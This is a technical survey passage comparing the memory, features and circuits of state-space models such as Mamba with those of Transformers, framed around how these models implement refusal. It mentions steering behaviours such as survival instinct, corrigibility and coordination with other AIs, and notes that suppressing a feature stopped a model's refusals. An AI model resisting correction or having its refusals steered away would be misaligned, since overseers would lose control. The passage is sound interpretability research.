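Here a_k is the fraction of the state that survives token k, and B now includes the step size. For a whole sequence, with one row of C, B and X per token, this becomes

Y = (L ∘ CBᵀ) X

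where L contains the products of the fractions, with zeros for later tokens, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Dao and Gu prove that this is exactly a masked form of linear attention, the softmax-free simplification in which C, B and X stand in for Q, K and V. If nothing fades, every a is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary linear attention.

Dropping the softmax makes a fixed-size state possible. The layer can add each product of B_s and x_s to a running total that decays over time, then multiply the total by C_t once, instead of comparing C_t with every earlier B_s. This total is the recurrent state. Attention-style comparison and recurrence are therefore two procedures for computing the same function.

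Mamba-2 lacks the softmax, which exponentiates the scores before rescaling them. Scores of 10 and 5 differ by a factor of 2, but after exponentiation they differ by a factor of about 148, so a softmax head can put nearly all its weight on one token. A Mamba-2 head has no such step, and its weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Dao and Gu stress that their equivalence does not cover softmax attention. Writing the exponentiated score as a product of a query vector and a key vector requires both vectors to be infinitely long, so they cannot fit in a fixed-size state.

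They also prove that in all SSMs, including Mamba-1, any block of the weight matrix on or below its diagonal has rank at most N, the number of state entries per channel. Rank is the number of independent patterns in a block. To copy a 100-token passage word for word with a single weight matrix, each of 100 output positions must point to a different earlier position, which requires a rank of 100. A Falcon Mamba channel has an N of 16, so it cannot do this, whereas one softmax head can come very close. The limit does not rule out copying by a whole model, which has many channels and layers, but an SSM must spread across them work that a Transformer can do with one head.

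### How much each model stores

Two models of similar size show how different the memories are. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each head works with 128 numbers, as follows from the model width of 4,096 and the 32 query heads that *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reproduces. For every token, the model therefore caches

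32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 numbers

with the factor of 2 for keys and values. Falcon Mamba's recurrent state holds

64 × 8,192 × 16 = 8,388,608 numbers

however long the text is. (A small buffer for the convolution comes on top, also of fixed size.) The two are equal at exactly 128 tokens. By token 4,000 the Transformer has stored about 31 times as much as the SSM. The break-even point depends on the design of the cache, since groups of four query heads in Llama-3.1-8B share their keys and values. Without that sharing it would come at 32 tokens.

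Falcon Mamba can in principle remember far more than 128 tokens. Its vocabulary has 65,024 entries, so 16 bits are enough to identify a token. If each number in the state also takes 16 bits, the state could hold the identities of about 8.4 million tokens. Llama's cache uses 65,536 numbers per token because it stores what every layer has computed about that token, in a form ready for comparison with any later query. At ordinary text lengths, the SSM lacks this ready access more than it lacks raw capacity.

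### Limits on copying and recall

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved how capacity limits copying. Consider random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of size D. There are D^L such strings, and a model whose state can take |S| different values can reproduce at most |S| of them, because two strings that lead to the same state lead to the same output. Hence

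error > 1 − |S| / D^L

A model whose state holds fewer than 1,400 bits must fail more than half the time when asked to copy strings of 300 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet. The proof assumes nothing about how the model updates its state, so it covers every recurrent design, including Gated DeltaNet and RWKV.

A two-layer Transformer can avoid this limit. In Jelassi and colleagues' construction, it takes the last few tokens it has written, finds where they occurred in the input, and outputs the token that came next. This works as long as no sequence of that length occurs twice in the input.

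Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, extended the limit to tasks with a one-token answer, such as naming the token at a given position or the token that followed a given word. When the question comes after the text, the model has only its state to answer from, so the state must contain the answers to all possible questions. If the state grows more slowly than the text, it eventually becomes too small to hold them. Letting the model write out its reasoning does not help, because the reasoning comes from the same state. They add that recurrent models can still retrieve from texts up to a length proportional to the size of their state.

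The practical gap appears long before models reach these limits. Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples. When they trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens. They also compared Pythia, a family of Transformers, with Mamba models that had the same training data and tokenizer. Mamba was slightly better at predicting text, but a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more names.

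Two of their experiments are particularly relevant to refusal. The model had to find a short sequence in a text and report what followed it. When the sequence came after the text, Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those in training, since it would have had to store the whole text. When the sequence came first, Mamba performed perfectly at every tested length and beat some of the Transformers, because it could store the sequence in its state and ignore everything that did not match.

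So the size of the answer matters less than whether the model has the question before it reads the text. For example, Wen and colleagues' list of impossible tasks includes deciding whether a word occurs more than a given number of times. This is impossible, even though it looks like a summary task, because the question names the word only at the end.

### Later results on the retrieval gap

Research since then has narrowed the gap and partly explained it. Dao and Gu tested small models on reading a list of key-value pairs and returning the values for several keys. Mamba-1 did poorly, while Mamba-2 did much better with the same state size of 16, and better still with 64 and 256. A larger state therefore helps, but so does something else in Mamba-2's design, and Dao and Gu do not know what it is.

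Zuo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from Falcon Mamba, that data and training matter more than architecture. The model averaged 64.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison cannot establish their conclusion, because the two models had different training data and none of the six benchmarks requires copying a long text. Still, the final stage of training, which used better data and some examples of instructions, raised Falcon Mamba's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 21.8 to 52.5. A weakness in a particular SSM may therefore be due in large part to its training.

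Falcon Mamba remained behind Llama on one of the six benchmarks, the multiple-choice test MMLU, scoring 62.1 against 66.4. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, trace such differences to a few heads. They cut Llama-3.1-8B down to about 4 billion parameters without losing its ability to do MMLU, then disabled one more head. Accuracy fell from 66 to 25 per cent, the level of random guessing, while scores on tests of knowledge hardly changed. One head had been condensing each answer option into its last token, and another had been picking out the right one. They found that a small number of heads perform the same two functions in SSMs, but with weights that change less sharply from token to token, as one would expect from a layer without a softmax.

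### Two predictions about refusal

These results support opposite expectations about refusal, depending on what refusal requires.

Suppose that refusal requires only an overall judgement that the request is harmful. Training fixes what counts as harmful, so the model knows what to look for before it reads the prompt, as in the task where the question came first and Mamba performed perfectly. The model can check each phrase as it arrives and store the result in a few slowly fading numbers out of the 8.4 million in its state. SSMs may even have an advantage. Jelassi and colleagues point to earlier experiments on tracking one small variable through a long text, in which the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, generalised easily and Transformers did not.

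A pure SSM should refuse less reliably than a Transformer when refusal depends on the exact wording of something earlier. For example, a company's instructions to its chatbot might contain 80 rules, one of which forbids the present request. Finding that rule is like looking up a name in a phone book. Or a user might define a harmless-looking code word early in a conversation and ask about it much later. In such cases, a hybrid should depend on its attention layers, though a few could be enough. Wen and colleagues prove that adding one Transformer layer to a simple recurrent network, together with written-out reasoning, lets it solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

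| Experiment | If a summary judgement is enough | If refusal needs exact lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a pure SSM with a Transformer after similar training | similar refusal rates | the SSM refuses less, mainly on long prompts |
| Insert harmless text before the answer | little effect while step sizes stay small | refusal falls as the text grows |
| Enlarge the recurrent state | little effect | refusal improves on long prompts |
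| Remove attention from a hybrid | most refusals survive | refusals drop sharply |

Both predictions may be right for different refusals, because the system-prompt result of Arditi and colleagues suggests that trained refusal and obedience to a written rule are partly separate. An SSM may also handle a single short rule at the start of a conversation, since it reads the rule before the request and can carry it in its state. It should start to have trouble when there are many rules, or when the rule comes after the material it applies to. A simple test would be to move one rule from the beginning of a long prompt to the end and compare the drop in refusals in a Transformer and an SSM.

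The last row of the table is hard to interpret if refusals disappear when attention is removed, because a need for exact lookup is only one possible reason. Refusals that survive the removal did not need attention. Bick and colleagues report that hybrids do the picking-out step in their attention layers, although pure SSMs can do a version of it without attention. A hybrid might likewise compute a simple verdict about harm in its attention layers only because that was easier to learn.

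### What a model can compute and what training finds

The proofs establish what a model could do with some setting of its parameters, not which setting training will reach. In the copying experiments, Mamba's state was large enough to hold the strings, but Mamba still needed far more examples to learn to use it than the Transformers did. The proofs also cover random or worst-case texts, whereas ordinary language is repetitive and compressible. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of natural passages, both architectures copied them less well, but Mamba declined more, and the largest Mamba model failed on every string of 300 tokens. A harmful request in plain English is closer to the easy case of ordinary language, while one in a cipher or a string of random characters is closer to the hard case of random text.

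The equivalence between Mamba-2 and linear attention also does not predict where safety-critical components will be. It holds for any values of the parameters, including random ones, so it cannot imply that a trained Mamba-2 has a counterpart to head 26 in layer 2 of Llama-2. Separately trained networks might solve the same task in different ways.

Researchers disagree about whether Transformers and SSMs retrieve information in the same way. Bick and colleagues found a shared mechanism, but a 2025 study by Arora and colleagues found that Transformers retrieved items by associating keys with values while SSMs used a more direct route. Arora and colleagues trained models of up to three layers on artificial tasks, whereas Bick and colleagues studied full-sized language models and attribute the disagreement to that difference. One of their two SSMs, Llamba-8B, provides less independent evidence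 because it learned by imitating the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B and may have inherited the mechanism from it. The other, Falcon Mamba, is a better test of whether an SSM develops the mechanism on its own.

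## Comparing what the two architectures represent

Several teams have compared the internal activations of trained Transformers and recurrent models. If the two represent the same things in similar ways, methods such as probing and steering should work on both, regardless of which module computes the features.

### Re-running Transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated three kinds of Transformer experiment on Mamba and RWKV. They steered the models, read next-token predictions from their middle layers, and probed for correct answers in models trained to give wrong ones.

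For steering, they used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the chosen letter, A or B. One letter matched a behaviour and the other its opposite. The steering vector for layer l was

v_l = mean(h_l | behaviour) − mean(h_l | opposite behaviour)

where h_l is the residual stream at the answer letter. This is the same kind of difference as the refusal direction. The team added a multiple of v_l to the activations and measured how much the probability of choosing the behaviour changed.

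They tested seven behaviours. Refusal is the most relevant here. Corrigibility (accepting changes by one's developers), survival instinct and coordination with other AIs bear on whether a model would resist oversight. The other three were sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards.

The fairest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a Transformer with about 3 billion. They had the same pretraining data, and the team fine-tuned both on the same chat dataset. Steering changed probabilities by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. It had little or no effect on several behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy.

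At 7 billion parameters, steering affected refusal and sycophancy less in RWKV than in Llama-2-7b-chat, although RWKV responded more consistently across layers. The weaker effect on refusal may have little to do with architecture. Llama-2-7b-chat had its developer's safety training, while the researchers trained RWKV only on general chat data, so RWKV may have had less refusal behavior to steer. They also measured refusal by whether a model chose the letter of a refusing answer, which is not the same as declining a request.

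The team also introduced state steering, which computes the same difference of averages from the recurrent state and adds it to that state. It changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining the two kinds of steering usually had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but the combined effect was always smaller than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already alters what the model writes into its state.

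Ordinary steering adds a vector at every token during generation, but in the writing examples the state vector was added only once, just before the reply. With a vector for "Use French" minus "Write in English", RWKV told a story about a dog in French. One edit to the state can therefore set a property of the whole reply, as a summary judgement of harm stored there would need to do. But the example doesn't show how long the edit itself lasts, because once the reply has begun in French, the French words already written could be enough to keep the model writing in French.

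The prediction-reading experiment used the tuned lens, a small trained map for each layer that converts the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. The predictions improved steadily with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in Transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the current token because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens.

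The team fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions, where the model's output was unreliable. Averaged over the tasks, six types of probe reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.78 in Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 in BTLM. On two arithmetic tasks, the probes did no better than guessing in either model. A detector for flagging the Bob questions as unusual worked slightly less well in Mamba. Overall, the probes were about as good in the recurrent model as in the Transformer at recovering information that contradicted the model's answers.

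### Matching features across models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared individual features. Their main pair was Pythia-160M, a Transformer, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Both use the same tokenizer and learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba, with 24,576 features each. They then ran both models on a million tokens and looked for the Mamba feature whose activity most closely followed that of each Pythia feature:

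ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, v_j)

Here v_i lists the activations of Pythia feature i over all the tokens, and v_j lists those of Mamba feature j. The method compares when features fire rather than their directions, so it doesn't need common coordinates.

An imperfect match isn't necessarily due to architecture, because two SAEs trained on the same model learn somewhat different features, and so do two copies of a model trained from different random seeds. The team measured both effects.

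| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One Pythia model, two sets of SAEs | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models | SAE training and the model's random seed | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | SAE training, the model's training run and its architecture | 0.74 |

Comparing Pythia with Mamba instead of with another Pythia model lowered the average by only 0.02. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia features, the two comparisons gave nearly the same score. More than 30 per cent matched a Mamba feature with a score above 0.95. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between the architectures. Repeating the comparison with a small RWKV model gave similar results, with slightly lower scores.

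The 0.02 may understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidate partners in Mamba and 294,912 in the second Pythia. The best match from a larger set tends to score higher.

The closest matches were the simplest features, such as those that fire on one punctuation mark or one word ending. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 were usually uninterpretable. A feature for harmful intent would have to be complex, since "kill" is harmless in "kill a frozen program", so the average probably overstates how closely it would match. Complex features also match less well between two Pythia models, so a low score would not show that architecture was responsible.

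Matching features tended to lie at the same fraction of the network's depth. For example, the best match for a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to be near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. If features related to harm follow this pattern, a researcher who moves a probe from one architecture to the other should start at the same relative depth.

### The off-by-one difference

Models with similar features may still move information differently. Wang and colleagues examined induction, in which a model copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the model predicts "Lovelace". In a Transformer, one attention head copies information about "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace". At the second "Ada", an induction head attends to that position and copies "Lovelace" from it.

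To find the mechanism in Mamba, the team used path patching. They replaced one internal quantity with its value from a run on an altered text, let the change spread only along chosen routes, and measured the drop in the correct token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Replacing the recurrent state in layer 17 lowered the logit by 8 to 10 points on average, depending on the distance between the two occurrences. The next most consistent effect, from layer 20, was at most about 2 points.

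They then looked for where in the text this state had picked up the answer. Replacing the SSM's input at "Lovelace" had almost no effect, but replacing it at the next token lowered the logit by 9 to 17 points. Mamba's short convolution had combined "Ada" and "Lovelace" and passed them to the state one token late. They call this the off-by-one motif and saw it again in a task about who receives an object in a sentence. Nothing in the architecture prevents Mamba from writing the information immediately, and they don't know why the delay develops.

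Both architectures use the same general strategy of storing a token together with its predecessor and then looking it up, but the information becomes available at different positions. If Mamba writes a harmful word into the state at the next token, a researcher who tried to remove the word by blocking the state update at the word itself could miss it. The experiments didn't involve harmful text, so whether this happens with refusal is an open question.

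### A figure of 99.98 per cent without a chance baseline

A much stronger claim of similarity comes from Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and report that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's SAE features align strongly with a Pythia feature. They measured alignment by Jaccard similarity:

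J = (tokens on which both features fire) / (tokens on which at least one fires)

A pair counted as aligned if J was above 0.35, and 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features had such a partner. But the highest J in the study was 0.41, so even in the best-matched pair, about 59 per cent of the tokens that activated either feature activated only one of them.

The team chose the cut-off after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. They acknowledge that the categories describe their data and are not absolute standards of alignment. They leave the comparison with random pairs to future work, so the 99.98 per cent figure has no baseline showing what chance would produce.

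Such a baseline could change the result a great deal, because chance overlap depends on how often features fire. If two unrelated features each fire on a share p of tokens, their expected Jaccard similarity is about p/(2 − p). That is 0.005 if each fires on 1 per cent of tokens, but 0.35 if each fires on 52 per cent. The team counted any activation above zero as firing, which raises the firing rates, and took the best of 32,768 Pythia features for each Mamba feature, which raises the score further. The overlap would be impressive if the features fire rarely, but chance could produce much of it if they fire on a large share of tokens.

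The three exceptions all involve formatting. One Mamba feature fires on the "External links" heading of Wikipedia articles, and another responds to a mixture of web-address slashes, hyphens and capitals in Spanish text. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that a limited recurrent state may force Mamba to combine unrelated formatting details in one feature. However, the Mamba SAE had fewer than half as many features as the Pythia one, which could have the same effect. The study by Wang and colleagues has less striking headline numbers, but it is better evidence of similarity because it includes comparisons that help readers interpret the scores.

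### Similar neighbourhoods in differently shaped spaces

SAE studies depend on how well the SAEs capture a model's features. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) avoided this dependence by comparing how activations are arranged in the residual stream. They found the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens in a Transformer and in an SSM, then counted how many neighbours the two models shared. The overlap was high between layers at similar depths. The models also arranged facts of the same kind, such as people's occupations, in similar ways.

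A single direction accounted for a large share of the variation in Transformer activations, while SSMs spread the variation more evenly. In Jamba2, a hybrid, that direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed, which suggests that attention causes the difference. The dominant direction did not hold unusually much factual information, since removing the leading directions harmed probes for facts about equally in both architectures. Still, a strong common direction can make unrelated activations look alike, so a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed cosine similarity would probably need a new threshold on an SSM.

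The final layers may also need separate treatment. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of a text's tokens at each layer of 21 models, meaning the number of directions the tokens effectively occupy. At the output, Transformers kept an average of 87.3 per cent of their peak diversity and recurrent models kept 55.2. But Gated DeltaNet kept 92.2 per cent, while the two original Mamba models kept 30.1 and 35.4, so recurrence alone does not cause the loss. Hybrids ranged from 15.2 per cent in Falcon-H1-1.5B to 82.9 in Qwen3.5-2B. When the team replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, the recurrent models had more diverse outputs than the Transformers on average, so the loss also depends on training. Low diversity in the last layer is a reason to test probes at several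 depths, though it doesn't mean that information about harm is missing.

*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model can use another's representations. The researchers ran the first layers of one model, converted the result with an adapter, and fed it to the remaining layers of another. They used an RWKV and a Pythia, both instruction-trained with about 7 billion parameters, and trained only the adapter. The adapter mapped activations from both models into a shared space, where their correlation was 0.901. The correlation fell to zero when the researchers paired tokens at random, so the adapter had learned a token-by-token correspondence. Even a linear map predicted about half the variation in one model's activations from the other's.

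A model combining the first 5 Pythia layers with the last 27 RWKV layers answered science questions about as accurately as RWKV alone. But no combination matched Pythia, and all of them became much worse at predicting text unlike the adapter's training data. The conditions were also favourable, because Kotama and colleagues chose two models with the same tokenizer, depth and width. The converted activations kept enough information to answer multiple-choice questions, but the researchers did not test refusal. A linear map can also carry a direction from one model to another, and researchers have since tried this with refusal directions.

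### Searching for differences

All these studies look for similarity, and a search for the best match always returns one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for features that only one model has. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for two models at once. The standard design favours shared features because they help to reconstruct both models' activations, so the researchers reserved part of the set for each model alone.

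Despite the title, both pairs of models in the study are Transformers with different designs, not SSMs. The study is still relevant because one of the differences concerns refusal. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the team found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds and had no counterpart in the DeepSeek model they compared it with. Suppressing the feature stopped these refusals, though the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

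So two Transformers can differ in a feature that causes refusal. If researchers later used a crosscoder and found a refusal feature in a Transformer but not in Mamba, differences in training would be as plausible an explanation as architecture.

The method also produces many false leads. Most features in the reserved sets did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones in the other model pair appeared in only two of three training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still encode the same concept in a different way.

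### What matched features can establish

The best-controlled comparisons use two models trained on the same text. This helps isolate the effect of architecture, but the shared text may account for much of the similarity between the models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite evidence that overlap in training data is one of the main reasons models develop similar representations. Commercial SSMs and Transformers are usually trained on different data, so their features may match less closely than those of Pythia and Mamba.

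A match also doesn't show that a feature has the same effect in both models. A feature that fires on requests for explosives might trigger a refusal in one model but only help to predict chemical terms in the other. Weng and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing in Transformer base models. Steering could test for such a gap, but it worked poorly on refusal in Paulo and colleagues' experiments.

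The models in the feature-matching studies have fewer than 170 million parameters and had no refusal training. Most of OLMo-3's refusal direction formed during post-training, so these models can't show whether post-training would produce the same direction in an SSM. The studies make it plausible that SSMs and Transformers recognise harm in similar ways, but provide little evidence about how either turns that recognition into refusal. Most of the comparisons also use the residual stream, where both architectures keep the same kind of vector, and leave out the recurrent state, where they differ most.

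A stronger test would be to train a Transformer and an SSM on the same pretraining text and refusal examples, find a harm feature that matches in both, and remove it from each. If refusals then fell by similar amounts and other abilities remained intact, the features would also match in what they do.

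## Tracing computations inside Mamba

Matching features cannot show which parts of a network carry out a task, so several teams have intervened inside Mamba while it runs, mostly on tasks that others had already traced in Transformers. The tasks were copying a name, recalling a fact and predicting ordinary text. The experiments show which parts of Mamba do what and whether the tracing methods work there, but they cannot locate a safety-critical component because none of them tested refusal.

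The main method is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two prompts with different correct answers, saves the activations from one run, and inserts one of them into the other run. If the answer shifts, the inserted activation carried information the answer depends on. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where that information is at each stage.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

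*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a Transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, identifies an indirect object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

The team worked backwards from the output with path patching, the method behind the later induction experiments on Mamba, and took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Once they had the heads that act directly on the answer, they searched for the heads that influence those, and so on. They arrived at a circuit, meaning a part of the network that does most of the task, of 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes do the main work:

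- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token and turn the name mover heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads, also at the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Among the remaining heads, negative name movers push against the right answer. Backup name movers do little until a researcher disables the regular ones, and then take over their job. Removing MLPs one at a time can understate their importance. The model could still do the task after losing any one of them except the first, but it failed after losing all the later ones. The circuit is unusually detailed, but it did not pass the strictest tests the team set for it.

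### The same task in Mamba-370m

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the smallest Mamba model that identified indirect objects well, with about 96 per cent accuracy. The model has 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used prompts with three names because the two-name version was too easy. A typical prompt would be "Anna, Ben and Clara went to the office. Clara and Anna gave a book to", with "Ben" as the answer.

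When researchers patched each layer's input at each token, the answer changed most at layers 0 and 39. Setting whole layers to zero also had the largest effect at these two. Many other layers had little effect, and the researchers could delete about half of them with little loss of accuracy.

The next experiment separated moving information between tokens from processing each token separately. In a Mamba block, both the short convolution and the SSM move information between tokens, and the SSM receives its input from the convolution. Replacing the convolution's input with data from the altered prompt therefore blocks both. The researchers did this in every layer, then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that most improved accuracy, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. They always restored layer 39 first. Layers 39 and 15 were in every final set, while layer 0 was missing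 from 82 per cent of them. Layer 0 apparently works mostly on single tokens, and layer 39 moves information about the names between tokens.

Inside layer 39, each name seemed to enter the recurrent state one token late. The layer's own convolution causes this shift. The convolution adds up separate terms for the current token and the ones just before it, so the researchers could patch each term alone. At the position after the name, the previous-token term mattered. If an earlier layer had already moved the name, the current-token term would have mattered there instead. The same one-token delay appeared in the induction experiments on a smaller Mamba.

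They then tried to control the answer by averaging the SSM's inputs at the token after each name, subtracting the average for one name and adding the average for another. This changed the answer as intended more than 95 per cent of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in the prompt but much less so with the fourth and fifth, which are repeats. The convolution in layer 39 reaches back only two tokens, too few to detect a repeat, so an earlier layer must have marked it. Patching the output of layer 39 affected the answer only at the last token, where the model produces the name.

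Both models seem to mark repeated names first and fetch the remaining one late. GPT-2's name movers are in the tenth and eleventh of its 12 layers, and Mamba's layer 39 (counting from 0) is at a similar relative depth, the fortieth of 48. But the Mamba account is much coarser. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso identify a layer with thousands of channels, whereas the GPT-2 study identifies individual heads. They also do not know how the earlier layers mark the repeats or how the later ones decode the answer.

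### Why the convolution matters

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) help explain the convolution's role. They trained small models to read a list of key-value pairs and return the value for one key. They then corrupted that key and restored the original activation at a single token before the second layer. In Transformers, restoring the activation at the value token recovered the correct answer, so the first layer had linked the key to its value. In nearly all the Mamba models, restoring it helped only at the final query, because the first layer had done the linking and the lookup. Further patching inside that layer showed that the convolution does the linking and the SSM does the lookup. Mamba could not learn the task when the team removed the convolution or shrank it to one token.

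On a harder task, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba models without a convolution instead learned the Transformer's two-layer method. Where a model performs a computation can therefore depend on which other components it has, even within one architecture. A safety-critical component in one Mamba variant might be somewhere else in a variant with a different convolution.

### Where Mamba recalls facts

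For factual recall, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of similar size. They ran a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan played, then the same prompt with Pelé as the subject. They inserted single activations from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and computed

indirect effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

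where each p is the probability of "basketball". An effect of 0 means that the activation restored nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

Across 400 facts, effects in both models stood out at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. The shift between these positions was sharper in Mamba. Up to layer 46 of 64, the residual stream mattered at the subject but had little effect at the end of the prompt, where its effect then jumped to 1.

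Mamba's modules corresponded less well to those of Transformers. In Transformers, MLP outputs matter at the subject and attention outputs matter at the end of the prompt. Mamba's SSM outputs behaved like attention outputs, but no component of the Mamba block specialised in the subject as MLPs do. If Transformers rely on MLPs to turn signs of harm into a refusal, the original Mamba may have no single module that does the same.

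Sharma and colleagues also inserted false facts by changing one weight matrix W so that

(W + E) k ≈ v

Here k is the matrix's input at the subject, v is an output that leads to the new answer, and E is a rank-one matrix, the simplest possible change. In tests on 2,000 facts, these edits worked well across a range of early and middle layers and in any of three matrices in the block. So a successful edit does not prove that the model had stored the fact in the edited matrix.

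*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) blocked communication between chosen tokens by setting entries of the hidden attention matrices to zero, nine layers at a time. The experiments used 672 facts that all the models recalled correctly. Blocking the path from a fact's subject to the last token in the late-middle layers made the right answer less likely in GPT-2, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon Mamba.

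The words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", mattered in the earliest layers of GPT-2 and in the later layers of the Mamba models. The convolution may explain part of this difference. If it delays information by one token, "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by" would enter the state at "is", so blocking "is" would also block information about the subject. Patching the convolution separately, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did, would test this conjecture.

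Endy and colleagues also sorted Mamba's channels by how fast they fade. Blocking the slowest third did about as much damage to the path from the subject as blocking all of them, and blocking the fastest third did almost none, as the mathematics of fading would suggest. In Mamba-1 and Falcon Mamba, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, and no one has yet explained why. This is a reason for caution in explaining why refusals rise or fall after a similar knockout.

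### A bottleneck late in the network

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a layer that limits Mamba whatever the task. They split the parameters of Mamba-130M into sparsely used parts and used entropy to measure how widely each layer's computation is spread over them. The entropy was highest at layer 20 of 24. Removing that layer also changed the model's output far more than removing either neighbour, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 813 compared with 1.0. They trace much of the effect to the learned bias of the step size Δ, the part of Δ that does not depend on the input.

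In slides for the conference, Mohan and colleagues list a bottleneck at a similar depth in five sizes of Mamba:

| Model | Relative depth | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 83.3% | layer 20 of 24 |
| Mamba-370M | 83.3% | layer 40 of 48 |
| Mamba-790M | 85.4% | layer 41 of 48 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 89.6% | layer 43 of 48 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 82.8% | layer 53 of 64 |

The bottleneck in Mamba-370M is next to the layer that carried names in the indirect-object task, although the two teams used different methods. Other tasks depend most on other layers. The handover in factual recall came around layer 46 in Mamba-2.8b, well before layer 53. Induction in a 130-million-parameter Mamba depended mainly on layer 17.

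To relieve the bottleneck, the team multiplied that layer's activations by a constant while the model ran, without retraining it. This improved results by an average of 8.27 per cent across six benchmarks and seven SSMs. The seven are a different set from the five models in the table and include other designs, such as Hyena.

The explanation for this gain is less certain than its location. The intervention in Mamba-130M multiplies 435 of the layer's 768 units by 5 and another 155 by 2, so it changes about three-quarters of the layer. The slides describe low entropy as the sign of a bottleneck, but layer 20 has the highest entropy in the model. When the team compared layers on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rescaling layer 20 left accuracy unchanged at 72.5 per cent, while rescaling nearby layers lowered it to between 59 and 69 per cent. Yet the paper elsewhere reports a gain of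 17.5 per cent on the same benchmark. The team also trained a redesigned Mamba that did better on long texts, but they changed several parts at once, so the improvement doesn't show which one had been the problem.

### Different heads, similar effects in Mamba-2

All these studies locate something by intervening on it. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a location found this way is the only one. It studies the state sink, Mamba's tendency to assign large step sizes to boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. The state sink resembles the way many Transformer heads attend heavily to the first token.

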